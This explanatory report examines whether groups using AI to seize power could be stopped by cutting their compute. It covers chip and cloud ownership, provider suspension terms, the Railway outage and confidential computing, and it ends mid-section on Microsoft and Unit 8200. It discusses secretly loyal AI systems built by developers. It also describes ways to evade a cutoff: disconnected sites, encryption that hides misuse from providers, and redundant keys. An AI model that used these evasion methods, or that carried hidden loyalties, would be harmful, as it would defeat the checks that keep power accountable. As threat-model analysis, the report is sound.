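# Rented and Foreign-Hosted AI Compute: How Easily Could a Group Seeking Power Be Cut Off?

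## What does it mean to depend on compute that others own or host?

Modern AI models run on specialised chips in large data centres, and most people and organisations that use the models own neither. This processing capacity is usually called *compute*. A company or ministry can rent it over a network, often from a firm in another country, and for ordinary users this mostly raises questions of price and reliability. But if a group relies on AI to gain or hold political power, and the AI runs on compute the group doesn't control, someone outside the group may be able to switch it off. Whether that would stop the group is an open question.

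### Chips, weights and inference

A data center is a building or campus full of computers, together with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them working. In data centers that serve AI, accelerators do most of the calculating. These chips perform many simple multiplications at once, which is most of what an AI model requires. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Developers train and run the leading models on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how companies that rent out compute could help regulate AI.

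During training, accelerators process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The finished weights are a very large file, but they fit on a few storage drives and are as easy to copy as any other file. Inference means running the finished model. The accelerators load the weights, take in a question or an instruction, and calculate the answer piece by piece. Because every answer requires new computation, a group cannot use the weights without accelerators, and if it has only accelerators, it still has to get a model from somewhere.

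When an interruption stops a training run, engineers can restart it from the last saved copy and lose some time, but when inference stops, the work that relies on the model stops until inference resumes.

### AI in place of soldiers and officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, argues that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and a workforce to keep the economy going. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gave the example of a military regime in Ghana that met such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed the country back to a more democratic government. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate.

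Forethought names three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build systems with a hidden loyalty to one person, which would emerge after an army or a ministry had adopted them. Or a few people could keep the best AI for weapons design, hacking and political strategy to themselves. All three assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. In April 2025, Forethought's three researchers judged such AI to be far beyond existing systems.

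Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as computationally efficient as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with roughly 1,800 for the average American employee. Running each copy is inference, which takes up accelerators for as long as the copy works. The same chips can run many copies slowly or fewer copies quickly, so a group that loses half its accelerators either loses half its AI workforce or keeps all of it at half speed.

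Soldiers can keep holding their posts after their pay stops, but an AI workforce in a distant data center stops all at once, within moments of the chips stopping. The timing of an outage could matter a great deal. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, told AXRP that a military coup succeeds by making everyone in the armed forces expect it to succeed, since nobody wants to be on the losing side of a bloodbath. If propaganda, surveillance and command systems all failed together during a coup, the outage would probably weaken that expectation as well as disrupt the work.

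Some uses of AI are much less exposed to a cutoff. A drone or robot with its own chips may keep operating after the data center shuts down. A secretly loyal system that a developer has sold to an army may run on the army's machines, so closing the developer's cloud account would not stop it. A group that uses AI to design weapons needs a lot of inference during the design work, but it keeps the designs if it later loses access. The most exposed group is one that has dismissed its human staff and must govern every day with AI that runs elsewhere. Forethought warns that a new ruler might defeat strikes and civil disobedience by replacing the strikers with AI, but this would work only as long as the AI kept running.

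### Renting, colocating and building abroad

"Someone else's compute" covers three quite different arrangements.

The most common arrangement is renting from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its computers over a network. The few largest are called hyperscalers. The customer, or tenant, gets an account and a contract but never handles the hardware. The provider controls the logins, meters usage and can give the same chips to another customer the next day. A tenant that has stored its model's weights only on the provider's disks can lose the model along with the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes compute providers as potential "enforcers" who act against customers that break rules. It also describes them as a more precise instrument than controls on chip sales, because a provider can adjust what it supplies to a customer over time, while a seller no longer controls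 a chip after selling it.

A group can also buy accelerators and house them in another firm's building, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord supplies space, electricity, cooling and guards. The group owns the chips and holds the passwords, so the landlord cannot log in to see what the machines are doing, but it can cut the power or lock the group out. If it does, the group may get its chips back once the dispute is over, but it will then need another building that can supply as much power and cooling.

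In the third arrangement, the group owns the whole data center, but it is in a foreign country, the host state. No commercial landlord can evict the group, but it depends on the host state for electricity, permits, visas for engineers and customs clearance for spare parts. Ultimately, it also depends on that state's police choosing not to enter the site.

These arrangements can be combined. A ministry in one country might rent from a cloud provider governed by the law of a second, and the provider might lease its data center space from a landlord in a third. The group may also rent the model itself, sending requests to the developer's service without holding the weights or the chips. The developer can then refuse particular requests without cutting off the rest of the account, which gives it finer control than any landlord has.

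### The parties that keep the machines running

| Party | What it contributes | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Accelerators, replacements, software updates | New chips and support; installed chips may keep working |
| Chip owner | The hardware, under a lease or rental contract | The right to use it |
| Operator | Daily running, maintenance, control of logins | Access to the machines |
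| Landlord and power supplier | Building, cooling, electricity | Power and entry |
| Network carrier | The link between the site and its users | The connection, while the machines run on unreachable |
| Home state | Legal permission for the provider or chip maker to deal with the group | That permission, through sanctions or export controls |
| Host state | Territory, grid, permits, policing | Lawful operation, and possession of the site itself |
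| Model developer, if the group rents the model | The model | Some answers, or all of them |

The home state is the country whose law binds the provider or the chip maker, wherever the data center is. Its two main tools are sanctions and export controls. Sanctions forbid dealings, including services, with named people, companies or countries. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to certain places or recipients. A *cutoff* is any act by any of these parties that ends a user's access to compute without destroying the hardware. This excludes attacks such as the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

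A single company can fill several rows of the table. Google designs accelerators, runs data centers, rents them out and develops models. It therefore has several ways to cut off a tenant that rents all of this from it, whereas Google's own leadership would have those same means of cutoff under its own company's control.

### What *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes on compute

Forethought comes close to this last point but does not treat compute suppliers as a check on coups. Its recommendations address AI developers, governments and independent actors, and it does not discuss a cloud company, landlord or host state turning off a coup leader's machines. Compute has a smaller role in its recommendations. For example, it recommends that AI projects disclose who is using AI systems, for what and with how much compute, so that others can notice illegitimate use and step in. The disclosures would go to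 employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and, where possible, academics, allied countries, civil society and journalists, but cloud providers are not on the list.

They also favour "vertical disintegration", for example by encouraging firms that specialise in adapting models and selling access to them, and by discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. They suggest that supporting the compute supply chain in several countries would spread decisions internationally even without a treaty. In an appendix, they propose that projects inside an AI company that use a lot of compute should need approval from more people. They also warn there that sharing a model widely may not be enough if a few people hold most of the inference compute needed for its best performance. Their closest proposal to a cutoff is a remote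 off-switch for autonomous weapons, under human control, which would act on the weapon rather than on access to compute.

Forethought expects safeguards to last longer when a power seeker cannot remove them alone. This general reasoning extends to compute suppliers, because a provider's control over its own machines is such a safeguard as long as the provider stays independent. Providers are far more independent of some power seekers than of others.

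### Four kinds of power seeker

The first is a head of government, or a faction inside a government, that uses public office to escape the limits on that office. In Forethought's illustrative case, a president keeps exclusive access to the most advanced hacking AI, uses it against the army's automated systems and disbands the legislature. This category also includes military officers who plot against their own government.

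The group seeking power could also be the leadership of an AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies use internally before any release, describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next system and gradually uses it to consolidate power. Such people already have the weights, but they may not have the chips, since some AI companies own data centers and others rent from a hyperscaler.

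A foreign ruler can control one country while relying on chips, cloud services or models subject to another country's laws. This dependence may go unnoticed in ordinary times, when the ruler is just a customer. Forethought argues that advanced AI could help someone seize power in an autocracy as well as in a democracy, but it designed its safeguards for democracies, so they offer little protection against this ruler at home.

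The fourth kind of group is non-state, such as an armed movement, a criminal network, or a conspiracy with no office or company behind it. It has to rent compute under its own name or a false one, buy chips quietly, or steal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that insiders or outside attackers could copy an AI system out of a company, but a thief who succeeded would have the weights and still need accelerators. The four kinds of group differ in who could stop them, and the first two may control one of the parties in the table.

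### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

A sceptic about AI-enabled power grabs can conclude from this that if a group relies on machines it doesn't own, the owners can cut it off. The argument has five premises.

1. The group needs compute that others own or host. A group that owns enough accelerators at home escapes at this point, so much depends on who owns the world's AI compute, where it stands and who rents it. The amount that a group needs also changes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on using chips as a lever of AI policy, lists progress in algorithms and hardware among the obstacles, along with narrow models that are dangerous and need little compute. Forethought puts the fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level at about threefold a year.

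2. Others can stop it. This has a technical side, which is whether a provider can close an account and make the closure stick, and a legal side: whether a government can order a provider to stop, whether export controls reach chips already installed abroad, and what a host state can do on its own soil.

3. They would notice. A provider sees how much compute a tenant uses more easily than what the tenant uses it for. Forethought observes that some misuse looks like perfectly legal activity, such as lobbying, and becomes visible only over many sessions. What providers actually monitor, and for which customers, decides this premise.

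4. They would act. A provider may have a contract to honour, revenue to lose or a government to fear. If Davidson's account of coups is right, there is a further difficulty, because people who expect the group to win have a reason to keep quiet, and that presumably includes the executives of cloud companies. The premise is at its weakest where the power seeker controls the provider or the government above it.

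5. The group could not replace the compute in time. Weights are easy to copy, so the issue is whether a group can find enough accelerators elsewhere before the cutoff defeats it, and whether spreading its compute over several countries beforehand would help. Among the problems that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists are diversion, evasion and "decoupling", all of them ways of getting chips outside the controlled channels.

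The sceptic's argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. The second, third and fourth premises must also hold of the same party. If a carrier could cut the line but doesn't know who is using it, and a regulator knows but has no power over the line, they can't cut the group off unless one tells the other.

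The table of parties supports the sceptic, however. If four parties each have an independent 30% chance of noticing and acting, and any one of them could stop the group alone, the chance that at least one will is about 76%. Both calculations use invented numbers. The second also assumes that all four parties serve a single site, as its operator, landlord, power company and carrier would. If the group's machines were instead split equally among four rival providers, all four would have to act to stop it.

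## Who owns the world's AI compute, where does it stand, and who rents it?

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with about 25% of the AI compute sold since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of its compute comes from the TPUs it designs itself. The other four buy mostly from Nvidia.

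Companies don't publish inventories of their chips, so these figures are estimates. For its *AI Chip Owners* database, Epoch uses chip makers' reported revenue to estimate how many chips they delivered, then divides those chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' research and press reports. To add up different kinds of chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations each can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion ignores memory and the links between chips, which also affect performance. Epoch counts a chip when its maker delivers it, which can be months before the chip runs in a data center, and leaves out chips smuggled into China.

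Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. An unsigned post based on Epoch AI's data, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives 20 million sold since 2022, about 16 million of them held by US-based cloud providers. These totals go out of date quickly, since the amount of new compute sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

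Governments own a much smaller share of AI computing capacity than they once did. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *GPU Clusters* that the private sector's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A head of government who wants an AI workforce will therefore usually have to rent or take it from a company.

### Where the machines are

Most of this compute is also physically in the US. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with data on domestic chip production and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The US share rose from 60% to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that uses the same data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on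 average.

An older method, which lists large clusters one by one, gave similar results. Epoch AI used it to estimate that the US had about three quarters of cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds. The US share looks reliable, but China's could be off by several percentage points.

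If US companies own about 80% of the world's compute and 72% of it is in the US, at least 8% is probably American-owned hardware in other countries, though the two figures come from different counts. The large campus under construction in Abu Dhabi will add to the compute abroad that depends on American companies. The rest is hard to locate exactly because much of it sits in ordinary cloud data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch's list of more than 60 giant sites, running or under construction in July 2026, accounts for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of those sites are in China.

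### Territory, provider and chip

A country can host many accelerators and still have little control over them. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides control into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that sold the accelerators in them.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu measured this through the public cloud, meaning compute that anyone can rent. Large providers divide their service into regions, each a group of data centers in one area, and tell customers which accelerators they can rent in each. The researchers used a method from their earlier work to check the regions of nine leading providers, which together have about 70% of the global market.

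Only 32 countries host data centers with the compute that advanced AI needs, according to Oxford researchers cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The same researchers found that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centers that other organisations use for AI work. One chip maker, Nvidia, supplies almost all of the accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

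A count of regions gives one with a few hundred old GPUs the same weight as one with tens of thousands of new ones. This probably partly explains why Nvidia looks so dominant here, when Stanford HAI puts it at just over 60% of world compute. Google and Amazon hold very large numbers of chips of their own design. The method also leaves out data centers that companies run only for themselves, such as Meta's. But the other big vendors are American too, so correcting Nvidia's share changes little for a group worried about US law.

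A ruler who hosts an American provider's data center full of Nvidia chips has local control over only the first level, the data center's location. Switching to a national provider improves control over the second level, the provider, but not the third, the chips. Many governments are now paying for something like this under the name of AI sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI sell to them and found that the products increase domestic control but often shift dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it.

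### Which AI companies are tenants?

Some of the best-known AI developers own very few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The last column of the table combines these estimates with Epoch AI's ownership database.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose machines |
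|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company's; Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave |
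| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its parent company's, some owned jointly with investors |

CoreWeave's business is almost entirely renting out AI accelerators. Epoch's intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the two companies divide their chips among their AI labs, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

The contracts are changing fast. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the deals OpenAI has announced for 26 gigawatts of accelerators: 10 from Nvidia, 6 from AMD and 10 of its own design with Broadcom. OpenAI's whole fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The Nvidia deal is only a letter of intent, so the total is a better guide to OpenAI's ambitions than to the chips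 it will receive. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, which would make it an owner as well as a tenant. SpaceX bought xAI, the one independent developer that owned most of its compute, and now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and to Google, a competitor that owns more compute than anyone else.

Cloud companies also run the developers' models on their own machines for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may have no operational control over that compute and so may be unable to move it to research.

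An OpenAI or Anthropic executive seeking power would therefore depend on compute rented from another company, such as Microsoft or Amazon, while one at Google, Meta or SpaceX mostly would not.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 30% of the 20 million sold by then. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably goes to others, though the developers' share is growing. A group outside these companies therefore has a large pool of compute to rent from, but the same few owners own most of it.

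### China as the alternative

China is the only country outside the US whose companies rent out AI compute on a comparable scale, and the only one with a large supply of accelerators not designed by American companies. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Two writers reached this number separately, one by counting chips and the other by estimating how much compute China's AI models would need, but they are confident only that it is right within a factor of ten.

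Much of China's AI compute is American in origin. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of what it counts as the country's total. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was using 36,000 advanced GPUs in Malaysia through a cloud partner. A foreign group that rented from a Chinese company could be using Nvidia chips without knowing it, and so would still depend partly on the US.

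A group that wanted to avoid American technology would need accelerators from Huawei, which are scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. An estimated 26% of the processors that a Chinese foundry makes for Huawei are usable, against 90% at TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's. Heffernan cites these yields in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank also rates Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, at about half an Nvidia H100. Fast memory is the tightest constraint. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, estimates that the supply of domestic memory limits Huawei to between 250,000 and 300,000 previous-generation chips in 2026.

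Huawei has built a large data center from its own chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Foreign customers must also compete with Chinese ones for these chips, because Beijing has told new state-funded data center projects to use only domestic accelerators. A group that does get access to Huawei machines has a Chinese supplier instead of an American one.

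### How many suppliers could serve a group?

The numbers in this table are rough estimates from the figures above, because nobody publishes a count of suppliers by the size of order they could fill. The chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, which is a reasonable figure for a current accelerator.

| Current accelerators needed | H100-equivalents | Suppliers based in the US | Suppliers based elsewhere |
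|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | Dozens | Dozens, including European and Asian firms |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | Perhaps ten | Perhaps five to ten, mostly Chinese or in Southeast Asia |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | Five or six: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX and perhaps CoreWeave | Two or three Chinese companies at most |

An order of 1,000 is about one eight-thousandth of world supply, and a group could place it almost anywhere. The middle row is less certain, but the Malaysian arrangement with ByteDance shows that a company in Southeast Asia can supply tens of thousands of GPUs to one customer. An order of 100,000 would be about two thirds of what OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2024, and about 9% of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China. Filling it with Ascend 950s would take 500,000 chips, well above Wing VC's estimate for a year of Huawei's output.

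These numbers show who has enough machines, but not whether those machines are available. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and the biggest owners have already promised much of their capacity to OpenAI, Anthropic and their own labs. Meta isn't in the bottom row because it has no cloud business. A new customer that wanted 100,000 accelerators at short notice might find one willing supplier, or none.

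The last column also overstates how many suppliers are beyond the reach of US law, because a provider based in Europe or Singapore that runs on Nvidia chips still needs American permission for some of its business. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November 2026 that requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data center in any country if it will give companies based in China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries access to more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. A group working through a company based in one of those countries would exceed that limit with even the smallest order in the table. Customers from elsewhere still depend on their provider continuing to get chips.

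Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how exposed such a provider can be. It imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, and press reports called it the largest importer in Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed's $13.3 Billion in Nvidia Deals* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a Reuters report on company records that put its Nvidia deals at $13.3 billion. By November 2026, the US government reportedly wanted to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that cannot be sold American technology without a licence. A customer that had chosen Megaspeed to avoid American law would still have depended on a provider that could lose its supply of new Nvidia chips.

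## How easily can a cloud provider cut off a customer, and would it?

A cloud provider can remotely shut down a customer's rented machines within minutes. Customers start, stop and reach these machines through the provider's management software, which checks the account behind every request. Once the provider suspends an account, the software refuses the customer's commands and shuts the machines down. It is much less certain that a provider would do this to a group seeking power, because the provider would have to notice what the group was doing and then choose to act against a paying customer, possibly a government.

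### What the contracts allow

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" under its standard agreement if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk, might be fraudulent, could expose AWS or someone else to liability, or materially breaches the agreement (AWS 2026). It can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities", so a government request may be enough.

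Microsoft promises more restraint. Its standard subscription agreement, dated March 2019 and still on its website in September 2026, limits a suspension to "the minimum necessary part" of the service and requires notice unless Microsoft reasonably believes it has to act immediately. Its separate *For Online Services* terms forbid customers to use the services "to violate the rights of others", which could cover much of what a group does while seizing power.

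Google (2025) gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy before it suspends them. But another clause allows immediate suspension for breaking any of a list of restrictions, one of which is a ban on violating that policy. As written, the terms seem to let Google skip the 24 hours. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to terms of service, reported in September 2026 that Google had also widened its right to suspend customers it considers unlikely to pay.

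| Provider | Notice before suspension | Grounds for acting at once | Stored data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes, but suspension can follow immediately | Security risk, possible fraud or liability, material breach, non-payment | No guaranteed time to retrieve it if AWS ends the contract for cause or at a government's request |
| Microsoft | Yes, and 30 days for non-payment | Reasonable belief that it must suspend immediately | Microsoft may delete it if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 60 days |
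| Google | 24 hours to correct a policy violation | Protecting its services, suspected intrusion, legal compliance, breach of listed restrictions | Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months |

These published terms mostly bind smaller customers. A ministry, or an AI developer that spends billions of dollars, negotiates its own contract, and under Google's terms a signed offline agreement replaces the online one. Outsiders rarely see those contracts. A strict one could forbid suspension altogether, but the provider would still be technically able to suspend the customer and would only risk owing more in damages. Under the standard AWS agreement that risk is very small, because AWS accepts no liability for the service being unavailable and caps its total liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A customer with better terms could sue for more, or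 ask a court to order the provider to restore service, but its machines would probably be off for days before a judge ruled.

### What stops, and in what order

According to its guidelines on suspended projects, Google can suspend a single project, which shuts down its running work and locks its users out. It can also suspend a person's access to all their cloud projects, or suspend a billing account, which stops everything the account pays for. A provider can therefore disable one department of a ministry and leave the rest running.

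When the machines stop, the accelerators lose everything in their memory, including the model's weights. A copy saved to disk survives, but the tenant can't access it. The provider can also rent the idle accelerators to someone else, and a tenant without a firm reservation may find them taken by the time it gets its account back.

Losing access to encryption keys can cause more lasting trouble. Customers commonly encrypt their files and keep the keys in a service that the provider runs, for convenience and protection against theft. If a group had copied its encrypted weights to another company's disks but left the only key in the suspended account, it could not use the copy. A careful group would avoid this by keeping a second copy of the key elsewhere.

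The tenant usually also loses its machines' internet addresses, because these belong to the provider. Phones, offices or drones that send requests to those addresses get no reply. Even if the tenant has spare machines in another cloud, it has to redirect all of those devices to them.

An appeal is slow by comparison. In a 2024 help page, Google promised a reply within two business days and said that a project might get no advance warning if a violation created a security emergency.

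### Google's suspension of Railway

On 19 May 2026, Google's automated systems suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and has about 3 million users. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's own timeline of the outage. Google suspended many accounts in the same action and contacted none of the customers beforehand. Railway says the suspension began at 22:20 UTC, although its alarms went off ten minutes earlier.

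Railway's engineers filed an emergency ticket and reached their account manager at Google, who got access restored at 22:29. All of Railway's machines at Google were still off, and Railway could not read its disks. The disks came back between 23:09 and 23:54. The network was not restored until about 01:30, and the machines began to recover only after that. Railway considered the outage over at 06:14, so a suspension of about nine minutes caused about eight hours of disruption.

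Railway also ran customers' software on AWS and on its own hardware, and those machines never stopped. But the servers that directed traffic to them relied on routing information from a control system in Google's cloud. They kept a temporary copy of that information, which began to expire at 22:35, six minutes after Google had restored the account. Users then began getting errors, and eventually all the software Railway hosted was unreachable in every region.

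InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) points out that spreading a system over several of one provider's regions doesn't protect against an account suspension. Separate regions help against a fire or a power cut, but they share the account. Railway's customers also couldn't reach their own database backups, which they could get only through Railway's dashboard or programming interface. During the restart, GitHub, which handles logins for many Railway users, began refusing some of the sudden flood of requests.

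Railway was a customer in good standing that Google had suspended by mistake, and it had an account manager to call. A group cut off on purpose could not expect to get its account back in nine minutes, as Railway did. But Railway's engineers hadn't planned for this failure, and afterwards they began moving the control system so that it would survive the loss of any one cloud. A group that expects trouble can do that work in advance, and would then lose only the machines it rented from the provider that suspended it.

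The case also suggests that a provider could harm a power seeker without openly taking sides. Google had given no public explanation of the suspension when InfoQ reported on it, and outsiders couldn't tell what had triggered it. A company afraid to cut off a government openly might suspend its account for ten minutes, apologise for it as an error, and still disrupt the government's work for most of a night. There is no evidence that any provider has done this, but a coup can succeed or fail in a night, so even a quickly reversed suspension could matter.

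### Hardware set aside for one customer

Large tenants often pay for dedicated machines, which no other customer uses. These give them predictable performance and some protection from other tenants, but the provider can suspend them as easily as shared machines because they still stand in its building and run under its management software.

A provider has less control over hardware on the customer's own premises. With Outposts, AWS installs its own racks in the customer's building and manages them over a network link to one of its regions. If that link fails, programs already running on the racks can continue, but the customer can't start new machines or change existing ones in the usual way. AWS would need to send someone into the building to take the racks back, and a customer with soldiers could refuse them entry. Microsoft's Azure Local runs on hardware the customer buys, and in its normal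 form it has to contact Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running, but the customer can't create new ones.

Providers have the least control over disconnected installations. Google sells a version of its cloud, aimed at armies and intelligence agencies, that never needs to connect to Google or the public internet, and Microsoft has a disconnected mode for Azure Local. Without a connection, the provider can't shut the installation down remotely. It can still refuse to provide software updates, repairs and spare parts or to renew licences, but this would degrade the installation over months or years rather than stop it immediately.

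A disconnected site only helps a power seeker if it holds enough accelerators. Customers typically buy disconnected systems by the rack, and each rack holds tens of accelerators, while a group that wants an AI workforce may need thousands. At that size the group is building a data center and needs the power, cooling and chips for one. An army could sensibly keep a small disconnected site for command systems and rent compute for everything else. A cloud provider could then cut off most of the army's AI labour, but the army could still give orders.

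### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a set of chip features that hide a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a processor must decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator with enough access could then read it. Recent AMD and Intel processors encrypt each virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The provider's software can still start and stop the virtual machine, but can read the memory only in encrypted form. Nvidia added similar protection to its accelerators with the H100.

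Before sending anything secret, the tenant checks the machine through a process called attestation. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key from its manufacturer. If the signature and measurement match what the tenant expects, the tenant's key server sends the machine the decryption key, and the machine decrypts the model's weights inside its protected memory. A group using this method could run a model on a hostile company's hardware without letting the company copy the weights or read the group's orders.

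Confidential computing would not keep the model running. AMD and Intel exclude denial of service by the host from what these features protect against, and it is hard to see how they could include it, since whoever runs the host decides which programs get processor time and can always shut the machine down. Confidential computing also adds a possible point of failure. If a chip maker revoked the certificates behind its signatures, a key server that checked them properly would refuse to release the weights. The group could change its key server to ignore the revocation, but would then lose its assurance that the chip was genuine.

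Confidential computing makes it harder for a provider to notice misuse. Google's terms let it review a customer's data when it investigates a possible violation, but that right is of little use if Google can't read the data. The provider can still see who pays, how many accelerators run and for how long, and how much traffic goes in and out. From this it can identify a very large AI operation, but it can't tell whether the operation serves a hospital network or a secret police force.

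### What providers look for

Cloud companies are good at catching customers who cost them money or endanger their systems. Unpaid bills, stolen credit cards, cryptocurrency mining and attacks on other computers show up in billing and network records, so software can detect them and act without waiting for a person.

A political purpose leaves no such trace. AWS promises not to look at customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law. Providers see more when the customer also rents the model. Google runs automated tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services and may log a customer's prompts when those tools find something. A group that rents only the machines and runs the model itself avoids that check.

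In the best-documented case of a provider acting because of how a customer used its services, Microsoft cut off part of Israel's military intelligence after a leak.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft and the unit then built a separate area for the unit in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. From 2022, the unit used it to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Azure gave it room to keep the calls of millions of people, up from tens of thousands of suspects before.

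The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call exposed the project on 6 August 2025. Their joint investigation, which +972 Magazine published as *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians using its services. In May 2025, an outside review commissioned by Microsoft had found "no evidence to date" that the army used its technology to harm people in Gaza, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025).

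Later accounts differ on how much data was involved, with some giving 8,000 terabytes and others 8. The original reporting supports the larger figure. According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch servers held a total of 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, but the documents don't show how much belonged to Unit 8200. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites a September Guardian report that put the surveillance data at up to 8,000 terabytes. Eight terabytes would hold only about 140,000 hours of audio. The unit's stated aim was to store a million calls an hour, which at one minute a call would fill eight terabytes in a little over eight hours.

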